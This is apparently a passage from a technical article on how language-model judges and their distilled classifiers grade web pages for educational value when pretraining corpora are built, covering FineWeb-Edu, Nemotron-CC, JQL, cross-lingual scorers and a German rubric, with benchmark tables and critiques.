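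The second could come from a university's notes on enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells:

> At steady state the complex ES forms as fast as it breaks down, so k₁[E][S] = (k₋₁ + k₂)[ES]. Replacing [E] with [E]ₜ − [ES] and solving for [ES] gives the rate v = Vₘ[S] / (Kₘ + [S]), where Kₘ = (k₋₁ + k₂) / k₁ and Vₘ = k₂[E]ₜ. When [S] equals Kₘ, the reaction runs at half its maximum rate.

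| Point | Evaporation | Enzymes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some educational information | yes | yes |
| 2. Part of a school subject | yes | yes |
| 3. Suitable for teaching, introduces key ideas | yes | yes |
| 4. Clear, with little irrelevant text, not too advanced | yes | no, too advanced |
| 5. Outstanding and thorough, nothing complex | no, too brief | no |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

The enzyme notes contain more knowledge and reasoning for their length than the evaporation lesson, but they get the lower grade. A strict judge might even classify steady-state kinetics as outside any school curriculum and give them a 2. The evaporation lesson would fall to about 2 if it appeared in the middle of a page selling tumble dryers.

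### From graded pages to a corpus

Hugging Face tested two sizes of Mistral's Mixtral and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct as judges, and also tried combining all three models' scores. Llama 3 alone gave the most reliable grades. It graded 460,000 pages drawn at random from a single crawl from early 2024.

The student is a linear regression on embeddings from the model Snowflake-arctic-embed-m. Penedo and colleagues froze the embedding model and trained only the regression, on 410,000 of the graded pages. Training this way takes little compute, but the student can use only the information already in the embeddings. The team then rounded the student's grades to whole numbers and compared them with the judge's on the remaining 50,000 pages, which gave the F1 of 82% at a threshold of 3.

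Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, the page that documents the student, cross-tabulates the two sets of grades for 46,867 held-out pages.

| Judge's grade | Pages | Share of all pages | Pages the student graded 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 12.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 26,512 | 56.6% | 70 (0.3%) |
| 2 | 10,322 | 22.0% | 764 (7.4%) |
| 3 | 3,407 | 7.3% | 1,867 (54.8%) |
| 4 | 807 | 1.7% | 705 (87.4%) |
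| 5 | 125 | 0.3% | 107 (85.6%) |

The judge would have kept 4,339 of these pages, or 9.3%. The student would have kept 3,513, and the judge agreed on 2,679 of them. That makes precision 76%, recall 62% and F1 68%. The published 82% is probably an average of two F1 scores, one for the pages to keep and one for the pages to reject. Here the second score is 97%, since most pages are easy to reject, and the average is 83%. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the student is 0.65.

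So the student discards 38% of the pages that the judge would keep. In nearly nine in ten of these cases, the judge gave a 3 and the student a 2. The enzyme notes, with a grade of 3, would have about an even chance of getting into the corpus. The student hardly distinguishes pages at the top of the scale, and it gave a 5 to only one of the 125 pages that the judge graded 5. Hugging Face warns that for high grades the student may rely too much on whether a page looks academic, and recommends using it only with a threshold of 3.

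The student reads at most 512 tokens, or roughly 380 words. Hugging Face's sample code cuts longer pages off there, so only the opening of a long page affects its grade. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026), which uses the student as a baseline for selecting training data, instead grades every chunk of a text and averages the results.

Scoring all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU. For comparison, Penedo and colleagues estimate that they spent 80,000 hours training more than 70 models for their test runs. The student's filter removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

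Those 1.3 trillion tokens include repeats, because Hugging Face removed duplicates within each crawl but not across crawls. It had tried removing them across all crawls, starting with the newest. In the oldest crawls this deleted about 90% of the text, and what remained was worse than what was deleted, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. The educational filter should remove much of that low-quality text, and Hugging Face acknowledges that better filtering could weaken the case for keeping the repeats.

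### Why the threshold is 3

To choose the threshold, Hugging Face trained small models on the pages left at each setting. Penedo and colleagues report 28 billion training tokens per run, while Hugging Face's online report gives 8 billion from one crawl, but a threshold of 3 gave the best average in both accounts. Stricter thresholds raised scores further on tests of knowledge and reasoning but lowered them considerably on the common-sense tests HellaSwag and PIQA. Selecting the top-scored text in QuRating also lowered PIQA scores. The likely reason is that people write about everyday tasks in recipes, hobby blogs and repair forums, which seldom resemble school lessons.

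The best threshold depends on the choice of tests. Five of the eight benchmarks in the average were mostly about common sense. On MMLU and ARC alone, a stricter threshold would have scored best.

The amount of text also matters. The student scored 488 of the 46,867 held-out pages at 4 or higher, about 1%. At that rate, a threshold of 4 would leave around 150 billion tokens of FineWeb, less than half the tokens used to train one model in the longest test run. A threshold of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion tokens, and Hugging Face also released that version because models trained on it did well.

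### The test run

In their main test, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu and other public corpora. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. The model with the second-best MMLU score, trained on a web corpus called Matrix, needed about 300 billion tokens to reach that level.

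The average over all the benchmarks rose by only about 2%, and the HellaSwag score fell slightly, so most of the gain came from exam benchmarks. ARC's school science questions are at the level the prompt describes, so a filter that selects school lessons should help with them, much as phi-1's filter for short, self-contained functions helped with HumanEval. The gain does not show that pages with a high grade are better training text for every purpose.

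### What the filter added and removed

Penedo and colleagues took 50,000 pages each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu to see which subjects the filter favours. They grouped similar pages into 100 clusters and had a language model label each cluster with a topic. Pages on education and teaching, and on history, culture and politics, made up a larger share of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb. Pages on business, finance and law, film and theatre, travel, and real estate made up a smaller share. The labels give only the subject, so they don't show how many of the added pages teach something and how many merely discuss schools. Wettig and colleagues found that some of their own ratings had wrongly counted the second kind as educational.

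A second check measured how well models trained on each corpus predict different kinds of text. The test texts came from Paloma, a collection of samples from many sources. These are some of the perplexities, where lower means better prediction:

| Text | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers on arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
| Wikipedia, mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 |
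| Wikipedia, natural and physical sciences | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| Code on GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Wikipedia, sports and recreation | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| Wikipedia, arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 |

The Wikipedia rows are especially informative because the articles share a format and style. Training on FineWeb-Edu improved prediction of science articles but worsened prediction of sport and entertainment articles, so the filter changed the mix of subjects as well as the quality of the writing. It also improved prediction of research papers, although the prompt was meant to steer the judge away from them. Perhaps the school science pages that passed the filter share much of the papers' vocabulary.

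Perplexity rose most on tweets, nearly doubling on those in white-aligned English and increasing by a factor of 2.3 on those in African American English. The FineWeb model's perplexity was already 2.5 times as high on the African American English tweets as on the white-aligned ones, and filtering raised that ratio to 3.0. A model trained only on FineWeb-Edu would handle informal writing badly, especially in African American English.

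In FineWeb, words such as "dating" and "singles" often appear alongside the names of religions. Penedo and colleagues found fewer associations of this kind in the filtered dataset, FineWeb-Edu, an effect most developers would welcome. The associations there reflect history and health instead. "Man" appears with "war" and "king", and "woman" with "pregnancy", "cancer" and "family", so the stereotypes have mostly changed rather than disappeared.

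*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) also found that the student gives higher grades to pages on some subjects, and to pages after a model has rewritten them in the style of Wikipedia.

### A looser definition of educational value

Tsui and Nguyen, two researchers at Ontocord.AI, built a similar filter at almost the same time but left educational value undefined. They considered it too subjective to define and doubted that a judge as small as Microsoft's Phi-3-mini could follow detailed criteria. In *Low Latency CPU Based Educational Value Classifier With Generic Educational Value*, they had Phi-3-mini label a million documents as having high or low educational value for a student and, as in Ask-LLM, used the probability of the answer as the score. They then trained a fastText classifier to imitate the judge. It averages representations of the words in a document, runs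 on ordinary processors and gives scores from 0 to 2.

It gives 1.59 to a passage on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of model complexity in machine learning theory, and 0.79 to an account of a football match. The wording of the FineWeb-Edu prompt limits the first passage to at most 3 out of 5, because the passage is far too advanced for grade school.

The scores of the two student models had a rank correlation of only 0.41 on a common set of test documents. Tsui and Nguyen looked at 1,778 documents that their student model had given at least 1 out of 2 and the FineWeb-Edu one had given 0 or 1 out of 5. To see whether the choice of judge explained the disagreement, they gave Phi-3-mini the FineWeb-Edu prompt. Its grades were usually within a point of Llama 3's. They matched for 45% of the documents, and were one point higher for 33% and one point lower for 13%. Tsui and Nguyen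 also read the documents and found that those with low FineWeb-Edu grades were often too complex for young students or did not follow school standards closely enough.

They conclude that the two definitions explain most of the difference, but another of their experiments suggests that the type of student matters more than that. Even when they trained a fastText classifier on Hugging Face's own grades, its correlation with the FineWeb-Edu student was only 0.58. Changing the type of student therefore accounts for a good part of the disagreement, and the prompt, the judge and the choice of training documents together account for the fall from 0.58 to 0.41.

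The loose definition accepts most of what the strict one accepts, plus many advanced pages that the strict one rejects. Of the first 100,000 pages in FineWeb-Edu, 87% scored at least 1 on the looser scale.

### Later uses and comparisons

Hugging Face later used the prompt for PDF files in 69 languages, and Nvidia has used it with other judges. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu* reports that the original prompt gave the most consistent grades of several variants. Hugging Face chose Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as the new judge because it was fast and its grades were close to those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. On 10,000 samples, its grades typically differed from Claude's by about 0.6 of a point, compared with 1.7 for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

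Only about 2% of the PDFs scored 3 or higher, so Hugging Face kept the top 10% in each language instead. The share of documents that reach a 3 depends on both the judge and the collection, so a 3 is not an absolute standard. Hugging Face's second reason for focusing on school-level material is that highly technical content was not associated with better results on the benchmarks it follows. The best level might be higher with different benchmarks.

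Other developers have used the student on corpora it never saw in training. For *IMU-1* (2026), a small language model, the developers used it to score web pages from *DataComp-LM* and kept those with an unrounded score above 2.75 for the first stage of training and above 3.2 for the second. With unrounded scores, a developer can set the threshold at any value and raise it as training proceeds.

The student's scores can also show how the web changes. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes scoring 10,000 pieces of text from each FineWeb release since 2015. Pages that scored 3 or higher held an average of 8.3% of the tokens before 2022 and 9.7% since. Some of the increase may come from text written by chatbots, because Hugging Face found that phrases typical of ChatGPT became much more common after early 2023. Meanwhile, over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu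 tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that were blocking Common Crawl's crawler by August 2025.

The corpus is still in use. Hugging Face last updated it in July 2025, according to the project's listing, *FineWeb-Edu* (2024). *EngGPT2* (2026) trained its model partly on FineWeb-Edu pages from crawls between 2021 and 2025. Researchers who need a convenient English corpus often use a ready-made sample of it. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026), for example, used a sample of 100 billion tokens in its experiments.

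In 2024 FineWeb-Edu beat every public web corpus that Penedo and colleagues tested. By 2026 researchers, including Garrod and colleagues, were using it as the baseline to beat with new filters. Training on it still gives good results on school science. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a model with 402 million parameters scored 56.0% on ARC-Easy after training on FineWeb-Edu and 51.0% after training on the *DataComp-LM* corpus.

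However, FineWeb-Edu's advantage can depend on the size of the model. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares it with RefinedWeb, an older web corpus filtered without a judge, on natural language inference, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was 5.0 percentage points more accurate at 240 million parameters but 4.4 points less accurate at a billion. This is one kind of task, and even the larger model is small, but most of the evidence for judge-based filters comes from test runs at about that scale.

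## Nemotron-CC and JQL: the same question for other judges and other languages

FineWeb-Edu's grades came from one model, Llama 3, judging English pages. Other projects have also graded pages on how useful they would be for teaching, but with a different judge, language or subject. Hugging Face, which made FineWeb-Edu, rewrote the rubric for mathematics to build FineMath, a corpus that favours clear explanations and step-by-step solutions over research papers. Nvidia tried other models as judges, and several European groups applied the rubric to other languages.

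### Three classifiers for one page

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens that Nvidia built because existing filters left too little text for long training runs. Removing near-duplicates cuts FineWeb-Edu from 1.3 trillion tokens to about 0.2 trillion, and the *DataComp-LM* corpus from 3.8 trillion to about 1 trillion. Meta trained even the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. A training run that long would repeat the pages in either corpus many times, and earlier research had found that repetition helps less and less after about four passes.

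Nemotron-CC relies on three classifiers. Two are students much like FineWeb-Edu's. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B each graded the 460,000 pages that Llama 3 had graded, on the same scale, and Su and colleagues trained a linear regression on each set of grades. They left out FineWeb-Edu's own student because its training on Llama 3's grades raised a licensing problem. The third classifier, from *DataComp-LM*, is a fastText model trained without a judge or rubric. Its examples of good text were instructions with answers and popular posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

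The three kinds of score are not comparable, so Su and colleagues convert them to ranks:

1. Each classifier scores every page.
2. For each classifier, they sort the pages by score and cut the list into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. The top 5% of pages get 19, the next 5% get 18, and so on.
3. A page's bucket is the highest of its three numbers.

Here is how that works for five invented pages:

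| Page | Mixtral student | Nemotron-4 student | DataComp-LM classifier | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson on photosynthesis | 19 | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Forum answer on an engine fault | 9 | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| Local news item | 11 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Product page | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| List of links | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Taking the maximum lets a single classifier put a page in the top bucket, bucket 19, as happens to the forum answer. That bucket would hold 5% of pages if the three classifiers ranked all pages identically, and 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, if their rankings were unrelated. It holds 12.6% of the tokens. The comparison is rough, since the top pages may be longer than average, but it suggests that the classifiers disagree a great deal about which pages are best.

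Su and colleagues found similar evidence when they directly compared the pages that FineWeb-Edu's student classifier and the *DataComp-LM* classifier rated as high quality on one crawl. Of the 11.4 million pages that at least one classifier chose, both chose only 10%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier chose far more pages from TheFreeDictionary and Britannica, while the *DataComp-LM* classifier chose far more from LiveJournal, IMDb and FanFiction.net.

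### What happens to each bucket

A bucket number gives only a page's relative position, so Su and colleagues measured how useful each bucket was as training text. They took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on 900 billion tokens and, separately for each bucket, trained it on another 50 billion. In each run, 34% of the new tokens came from the bucket under test and the rest from the usual mixture. Bucket 19 did much better than all the others, while buckets 12 to 18 hardly differed from one another. They used these results to group the buckets under five labels.

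| Label | Buckets | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens | Rewritten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 | 12.6% | Yes, in five ways |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 | 11.5% | No |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 | 46.2% | No |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 | 20.4% | No |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 | 9.2% | Yes, in the style of Wikipedia |

The line between medium-high and medium has little support in the test, which found almost no difference there.

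The labels also determine which pages go through the older rule-based filters. On 13 crawls, a standard set of rules plus a perplexity filter deleted 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's student had graded 3 or higher, so Su and colleagues apply the rules only to lower-quality text. In test runs this gave an MMLU score of 57.5%, compared with 54.1% with the rules applied to everything and 55.5% without any rules, though the average of the other benchmarks barely changed.

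Su and colleagues rewrote the pages with Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and gave it short segments because it tended to oversimplify longer ones. They rewrote low-scoring pages to remove noise and errors, and one prompt asks for a paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia. They rewrote high-scoring pages to get fresh text instead of repeating the same pages. For these, the model paraphrases, condenses, extracts the knowledge as prose, lists the facts, or writes questions and answers, which the team appended to the original segment. The rewriting produced 336 billion new tokens from low-scoring pages and 1.5 trillion from high-scoring ones.

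The gains from rewriting were modest. Replacing the low-quality pages with rewritten versions raised the average benchmark score from 52.5% to 54.0% but lowered the MMLU score from 48.2% to 47.1%. Su and colleagues suspect that the rewriting introduced false information, but they did not check the rewritten text for accuracy. For the high-quality pages, they started with a mixture that repeated each page eight times. Replacing four of the repeats with rewritten text raised the average from 55.8% to 56.7%.

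### How much the choice of judge mattered

One experiment in *Nemotron-CC* comes close to isolating the effect of the judge. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models for a trillion tokens on the pages that each classifier rated as high quality in 13 crawls. Three of the classifiers were trained on the same 460,000 pages and differ mainly in which language model graded those pages.

| Classifier | Share of tokens rated high | MMLU | Average of nine other benchmarks | The same without Social IQA |
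|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu's student (Llama 3 70B) | 8% | 55.4% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| Mixtral 8x22B's student | 9% | 53.2% | 58.1% | 59.6% |
| Nemotron-4 340B's student | 14% | 54.9% | 58.0% | 61.0% |
| *DataComp-LM* classifier | 11% | 56.0% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| Maximum of the last three | 25% | 56.4% | 59.4% | 61.1% |

The judges differ by about two points on MMLU, and the largest judge did not produce the best result. With one model per row, some of this could be chance. The combined method's lead over its parts also depends on one benchmark. Two of the models scored about 12 points below the other three on Social IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, which lowers their averages by more than two points. In the last column, which leaves out Social IQA, the *DataComp-LM* classifier, used alone, does best. The better argument for combining classifiers is that the combined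 method accepts about a quarter of the tokens, two to three times as many as any single classifier, and the models trained on that text do no worse.

The comparison of whole corpora used the same model size and training length. The corpus under test supplied 73% of the tokens, and a fixed mixture of books, papers, code and other text supplied the rest.

| Corpus | Distinct original tokens (trillions) | MMLU | Average of ten benchmarks |
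|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 | 42.9% | 53.2% |
| *DataComp-LM* | 1.0 | 53.4% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron-CC, all | 4.4 | 53.0% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 0.6 | 59.0% | 60.1% |

FineWeb-Edu's student appears in both experiments, and models trained on its selections scored 42.9% on MMLU in one and 55.4% in the other. Su and colleagues do not explain the 12.5-point gap, but the corpora differ in the age of their crawls and in how thoroughly they were deduplicated. If those differences are the cause, how the text was prepared affected the score several times more than which of the three models graded it.

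A model trained on the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on *DataComp-LM*, but nearly half the tokens in that part are original segments followed by generated questions and answers. The prompt used to generate them specifies formats such as yes/no and multiple-choice, which most benchmarks also use, so the gain cannot be attributed to the classifiers alone.

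The main test of the full corpus was a training run of 15 trillion tokens, of which it supplied 7.2 trillion. The run used pages labelled medium or better for the first 9 trillion tokens and only pages labelled high for the last 6 trillion. The model scored 70.3% on MMLU, against 65.3% for a Llama 3.1 model with the same number of parameters and the same amount of training. Across ten benchmarks, it averaged 64.7% and Llama averaged 64.2%, though Llama did better on six of the ten.

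### Human grades first

Nvidia's experiments tested the final models, but not whether the judges graded text as people would. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (Ali, Brack and colleagues, 2025) started with human grades. Its method, JQL (pronounced "jackal"), uses FineWeb-Edu's rubric unchanged, so it grades only educational value.

Ali and colleagues took 511 English pages that Llama 3 had graded for FineWeb-Edu, with 100 pages for each grade from 0 to 4 and 11 for grade 5. Fifteen raters used the FineWeb-Edu prompt as their guidelines. Some raters in a pilot had misunderstood the task despite having the prompt, so the team held a training session before the main study. Three people then graded each page, which received the most common grade, or the average if all three differed.

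On 78.5% of the pages, at least two of the three raters gave the same grade. Raters choosing at random among six grades would do so on 44%. The highest and lowest grades were at most two points apart on 86% of the pages, but a two-point difference can decide whether a page gets into FineWeb-Edu. Ali and colleagues reread the few pages whose grades were more than three points apart and found their educational value "highly subjective".

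The fifteen raters were colleagues from the laboratory, some of whom co-wrote the study. Twelve had degrees in computing, and the others had studied mathematics, physics, and English and German. None had a degree in education, although the rubric covers teaching in schools.

Ali and colleagues then translated the 511 pages into 35 European languages, using DeepL for 22 and GPT-4o for 13. Native speakers of six of the languages checked some of the translations and found them good. Twelve candidate judge models graded every version three times. The prompt and the judges' answers stayed in English, since models can often process a language better than they can generate it.

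The measure of agreement was Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, measures how closely two rankings match. These are the averages over the 35 languages:

| Judge | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.699 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.684 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.682 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.680 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.645 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.640 |
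| Phi-4 14B | 0.630 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.626 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.617 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.588 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.462 |

Only the smallest model did badly, and above that size larger judges were not consistently better. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters beat the 27-billion version, and the 72-billion Qwen did worse than the 32-billion one. The best judges performed similarly across languages. In the 13 languages that Ali and colleagues report individually, Gemma 3's correlation ranged from 0.678 in German to 0.721 in Polish.

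Gemma 3's results also show why they chose a measure based on rank. It tended to grade pages about a point higher than people did, so it had one of the worst F1 scores of the twelve, but it put the pages in the best order. Hugging Face found that Gemma 3's grades for PDFs differed from Claude's by 1.7 points on average, which may partly be the same effect. A threshold of 3 lets through many more pages with Gemma 3 as judge than with Llama or Mistral.

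The figures probably overstate how well the judges perform. The sample has as many pages graded 4 as graded 1, while most pages on the real web get low grades, and ranking pages is easier when they are spread evenly over the scale. The test also gives little evidence of how well the judges grade pages that people wrote in Lithuanian or Maltese, because every page was originally in English and covers topics found on English-language sites.

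### One student for 35 languages

The three best judges from different developers, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small, then graded up to 500,000 pages in each language, over 14 million in all. This took about 24,500 GPU-hours. The pages came from FineWeb2, Hugging Face's multilingual successor to FineWeb, before rule-based filtering.

The student feeds the output of a frozen embedding model, Snowflake's Arctic Embed 2.0, into a small neural network with one hidden layer of about 1,000 units. The embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together even when they are in different languages. Ali and colleagues trained one small network on each judge's grades, using 500,000 pages spread evenly over the languages, and more data brought no clear improvement. Because the three networks share one embedding, adding another takes almost no extra compute, and it could grade a different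 property. Training the embedding model as well took hours per pass through the data instead of a minute and gave worse results.

JQL's student reads up to 8,192 tokens, while FineWeb-Edu's reads only the first 512. The longer input raised the correlation with human grades by about 7 points on a scale of 100, and by up to 12 in languages such as Irish and Maltese.

The students agreed with people slightly better than their judges did. Averaged over the languages, the student trained on Mistral's grades reached 0.745, against 0.680 for Mistral. This is partly because a student gives fractional scores, so fewer pages tie. Ali and colleagues attribute the rest of the improvement to the embedding model.

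JQL keeps a page only if all three of its scores pass their thresholds, whereas in Nemotron-CC one favourable classifier is enough. Ali and colleagues set each student's threshold as a percentile of its own scores, so it doesn't matter if one student scores more generously than another. Requiring agreement makes sense when the classifiers apply the same rubric and differ mostly by error, and the rankings of the three JQL students do correlate above 0.87. It would work poorly for Nemotron-CC, because the *DataComp-LM* classifier selects for something else and requiring agreement would discard most of what it adds.

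For each of 13 languages, Ali and colleagues trained models of 2 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens in that language, or 14 billion where text was scarce. They measured the probability that the models gave to the correct answers in translated versions of MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC, and compared the results with those of models trained on text filtered by FineWeb2's own rules.

| Threshold for each student | Tokens kept, relative to FineWeb2 | Final benchmark result, relative to FineWeb2 |
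|---|---|---|
| 60th percentile | +4.8% | +4.6% |
| 70th percentile | −15.8% | +7.2% |

With the lower threshold, the judges select more and better text than the rules do, which matters for languages with little text. But the gains are relative and the probabilities were low, so a 7.2% increase raises a probability of 5% to less than 5.4%. Performance did not clearly improve for Lithuanian and Ukrainian, although the selections were up to 23% and 33% larger than FineWeb2's.

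Ali and colleagues also compared three students with one on Spanish. Using Gemma's student alone or Llama's student alone led to nearly equal models, although Gemma was a much less accurate judge on the classification test. Both models did worse than the one trained on pages that all three students accepted, and they take this as evidence for combining judges. But passing three thresholds at the 70th percentile is harder than passing one, and stricter selection generally improved results in JQL. A fair comparison would let each method keep the same number of tokens.

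### Carrying an English scorer to other languages

JQL's method required judges to grade pages in every language, but its results suggest that this may be unnecessary. Students trained only on languages from other families had a correlation of 0.704 with the human grades, compared with 0.739 for students trained on the language itself. The finished students also worked on Arabic, Thai and Chinese, which were not in their training data, and the text they selected trained better models than the text selected by FineWeb2's rules. The amount of text they kept ranged from 2% more than the rules kept for Arabic to 40% less for Thai.

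Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026). They used Qwen3-32B to translate about 5 million FineWeb2 pages in 100 languages into English, with instructions to preserve even typing errors. They scored the translations with FineWeb-Edu's student and the *DataComp-LM* classifier, then trained a small network to predict those scores from embeddings of the original pages, so the finished classifier needs no translation. Because the network trains on the original pages, its training data is typical of each language's web, unlike JQL's test set of translated English pages.

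JQL selected the top 10% of pages in each language and trained multilingual models on them. The strongest baseline was a classifier trained on reference texts in many languages. The 1-billion-parameter model was trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens, while the two larger ones started from existing models and were trained on another 50 and 63 billion tokens.

| Selection | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
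|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb and FineWeb2, rules only | 38.5% | 44.0% | 52.9% |
| Classifier trained on multilingual reference texts | 41.2% | 45.1% | 53.4% |
| Adapted FineWeb-Edu scorer | 41.4% | 45.0% | 53.2% |
| Adapted *DataComp-LM* scorer | 40.9% | 45.3% | 53.4% |

The adapted scorers match the rival at every size. The differences at 8 billion parameters are tiny, as expected when the selected text makes up less than 1% of the model's training data. A version of the FineWeb-Edu scorer trained only on English pages, without translations, also clearly beat the rules at the smallest size, so the embedding model must have carried the English criteria over to the other languages.

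An English scorer may favour pages about English-speaking countries. Sabolčec and colleagues tested for this with CulturalBench, which covers knowledge of customs around the world. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% when trained on pages selected by the adapted FineWeb-Edu scorer, 61.4% with the classifier built on multilingual texts, and 59.3% with the English-only version. Translated training pages therefore seem to help, but the evidence is thin. Scores for single countries vary a lot, and the two for France, 64.3% and 57.1%, could differ by only one answer, since they match nine and eight correct out of 14.

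For languages outside the 100, they compared the scorer with three judges that used a prompt almost identical to FineWeb-Edu's. The correlations were positive except for one judge on Asháninka, spoken in Peru, and one judge on Hote, spoken in Papua New Guinea. No human had graded these pages, so the result shows that the scorer and the judges agree with each other but doesn't show whether either is right. The scores were also lower in languages missing from the training data, even for good text. A fixed threshold would therefore remove too many pages in the languages that have the fewest, which is another reason to keep a percentage of the pages in each language.

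In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about classifiers trained on reference texts instead of a judge's grades. They used a classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic to select French pages. A one-billion-parameter model trained on those pages averaged 41.5%, compared with 40.9% when trained on pages selected by a French classifier and 39.5% when trained on unfiltered French text.

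The Nordic classifier's lead of 0.6 points is smaller than the 0.8 points by which French results shifted when Turki and colleagues changed only the random sample that trained the classifier. The reference texts also included questions from two of the benchmarks, INCLUDE (a test of regional knowledge) and a multilingual MMLU. A gain of nearly four points on INCLUDE accounts for most of the Nordic classifier's lead. Perhaps the classifier learned what exam questions look like, which would carry over easily from Swedish to French.

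A classifier trained on Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian and Catalan agreed less with the French classifier than the Nordic one did (rank correlation 0.71 versus 0.88). Turki and colleagues suggest that the closely related grammar interfered. But the five-language classifier was also trained on a larger and different set of reference texts, which alone could explain the lower agreement.

The share of text kept mattered at least as much as the source of the classifier. With a classifier trained on many languages at once, keeping 15% of the French pages instead of 10% raised the average from 40.6% to 42.1%. In Arabic, which has less text, keeping 56% worked better than keeping 10% and repeating it ten times.

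### The rubric in German

The developers of ELMOD, a German and English model with 2.7 billion parameters from the Fraunhofer Institute for Integrated Circuits, translated the rubric itself. *From Data to Device* gives the German prompt, which adds two rules to the five points. A page gets 0 if it is mainly a table of contents or an outline, or if it is a single word or an unintelligible string. The first rule targets pages that name many school subjects but explain none of them.

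The translation also changed the school level, from "primary school to grade school" in the English prompt to primary or secondary school in the German one. However, the fourth point still requires material no harder than primary school, while the fifth again allows secondary-school material. A good chemistry lesson for 15-year-olds would miss the fourth point but could satisfy the fifth, and the prompt has no instruction for that case.

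Mistral Small graded 1.4 million pages, and a linear regression learned to predict the grades. Three of the six test models trained on 20 billion tokens of pages that scored above 1, 2 or 3. A fourth trained on all pages that had passed the rule-based filters, a fifth on pages those filters had rejected, and the sixth on rewritten versions of pages that scored between 1.5 and 2.

| Training text | Words left in one crawl | Result on German benchmarks |
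|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the rules | – | Worst, though the model still learned |
| All pages that passed the rules | 100% | Better |
| Score of at least 1 | 48% | No further gain |
| Score of at least 2 | 17% | Better again |
| Score of at least 3 | 4% | No further gain |
| Scores from 1.5 to 2, rewritten | – | Level with scores of at least 2 or 3 |

The developers chose a threshold of 2, which keeps more than four times as much text as FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 with no measurable loss. The German judge, the changed prompt and the different benchmarks could each explain the lower threshold, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

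The rewritten pages did surprisingly well, given that the originals had scored below the threshold. The developers had Qwen3-8B turn each page into a textbook chapter for experts, a chapter for ten-year-olds or a blog post. Nvidia's prompts mostly forbid adding information, but the German blog prompt tells the model to make something up from the keywords if the page has too little context. Benchmarks of school knowledge and common sense would catch few of the errors this could introduce.

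## DataMan and Meta-rater: finding the criteria and their weights by experiment

QuRating, FineWeb-Edu and the rubrics based on it all grade properties that people picked. Two methods from 2025 rely less on the developers' intuition. In DataMan, a language model worked out what to grade. In *Meta-rater*, Zhuang, Peng and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of tiny training runs to decide how to weight 25 scores.

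### Criteria from the best- and worst-predicted texts

DataMan, short for "data manager", comes from researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba. They started with a mixture of web pages, books, research papers, code and Wikipedia, and took the 2% of documents that a language model predicted worst (those with the highest perplexity) and the 2% it predicted best. They then asked a much stronger model to explain what made these texts hard or easy to predict, and refined its answers into 13 criteria.

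The idea is that pretraining consists of lowering perplexity, so whatever makes a text's perplexity unusual should affect how much a model learns from it. But bad text can have very low perplexity, like a menu repeated fifty times, or very high perplexity, like a page of garbled characters. So perplexity is used only to choose the examples, and the strong model has to decide which of their properties are good.

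The 13 criteria fall roughly into five groups:

| Group | Criterion | What earns a high grade |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Semantic density | Little redundant or irrelevant text |
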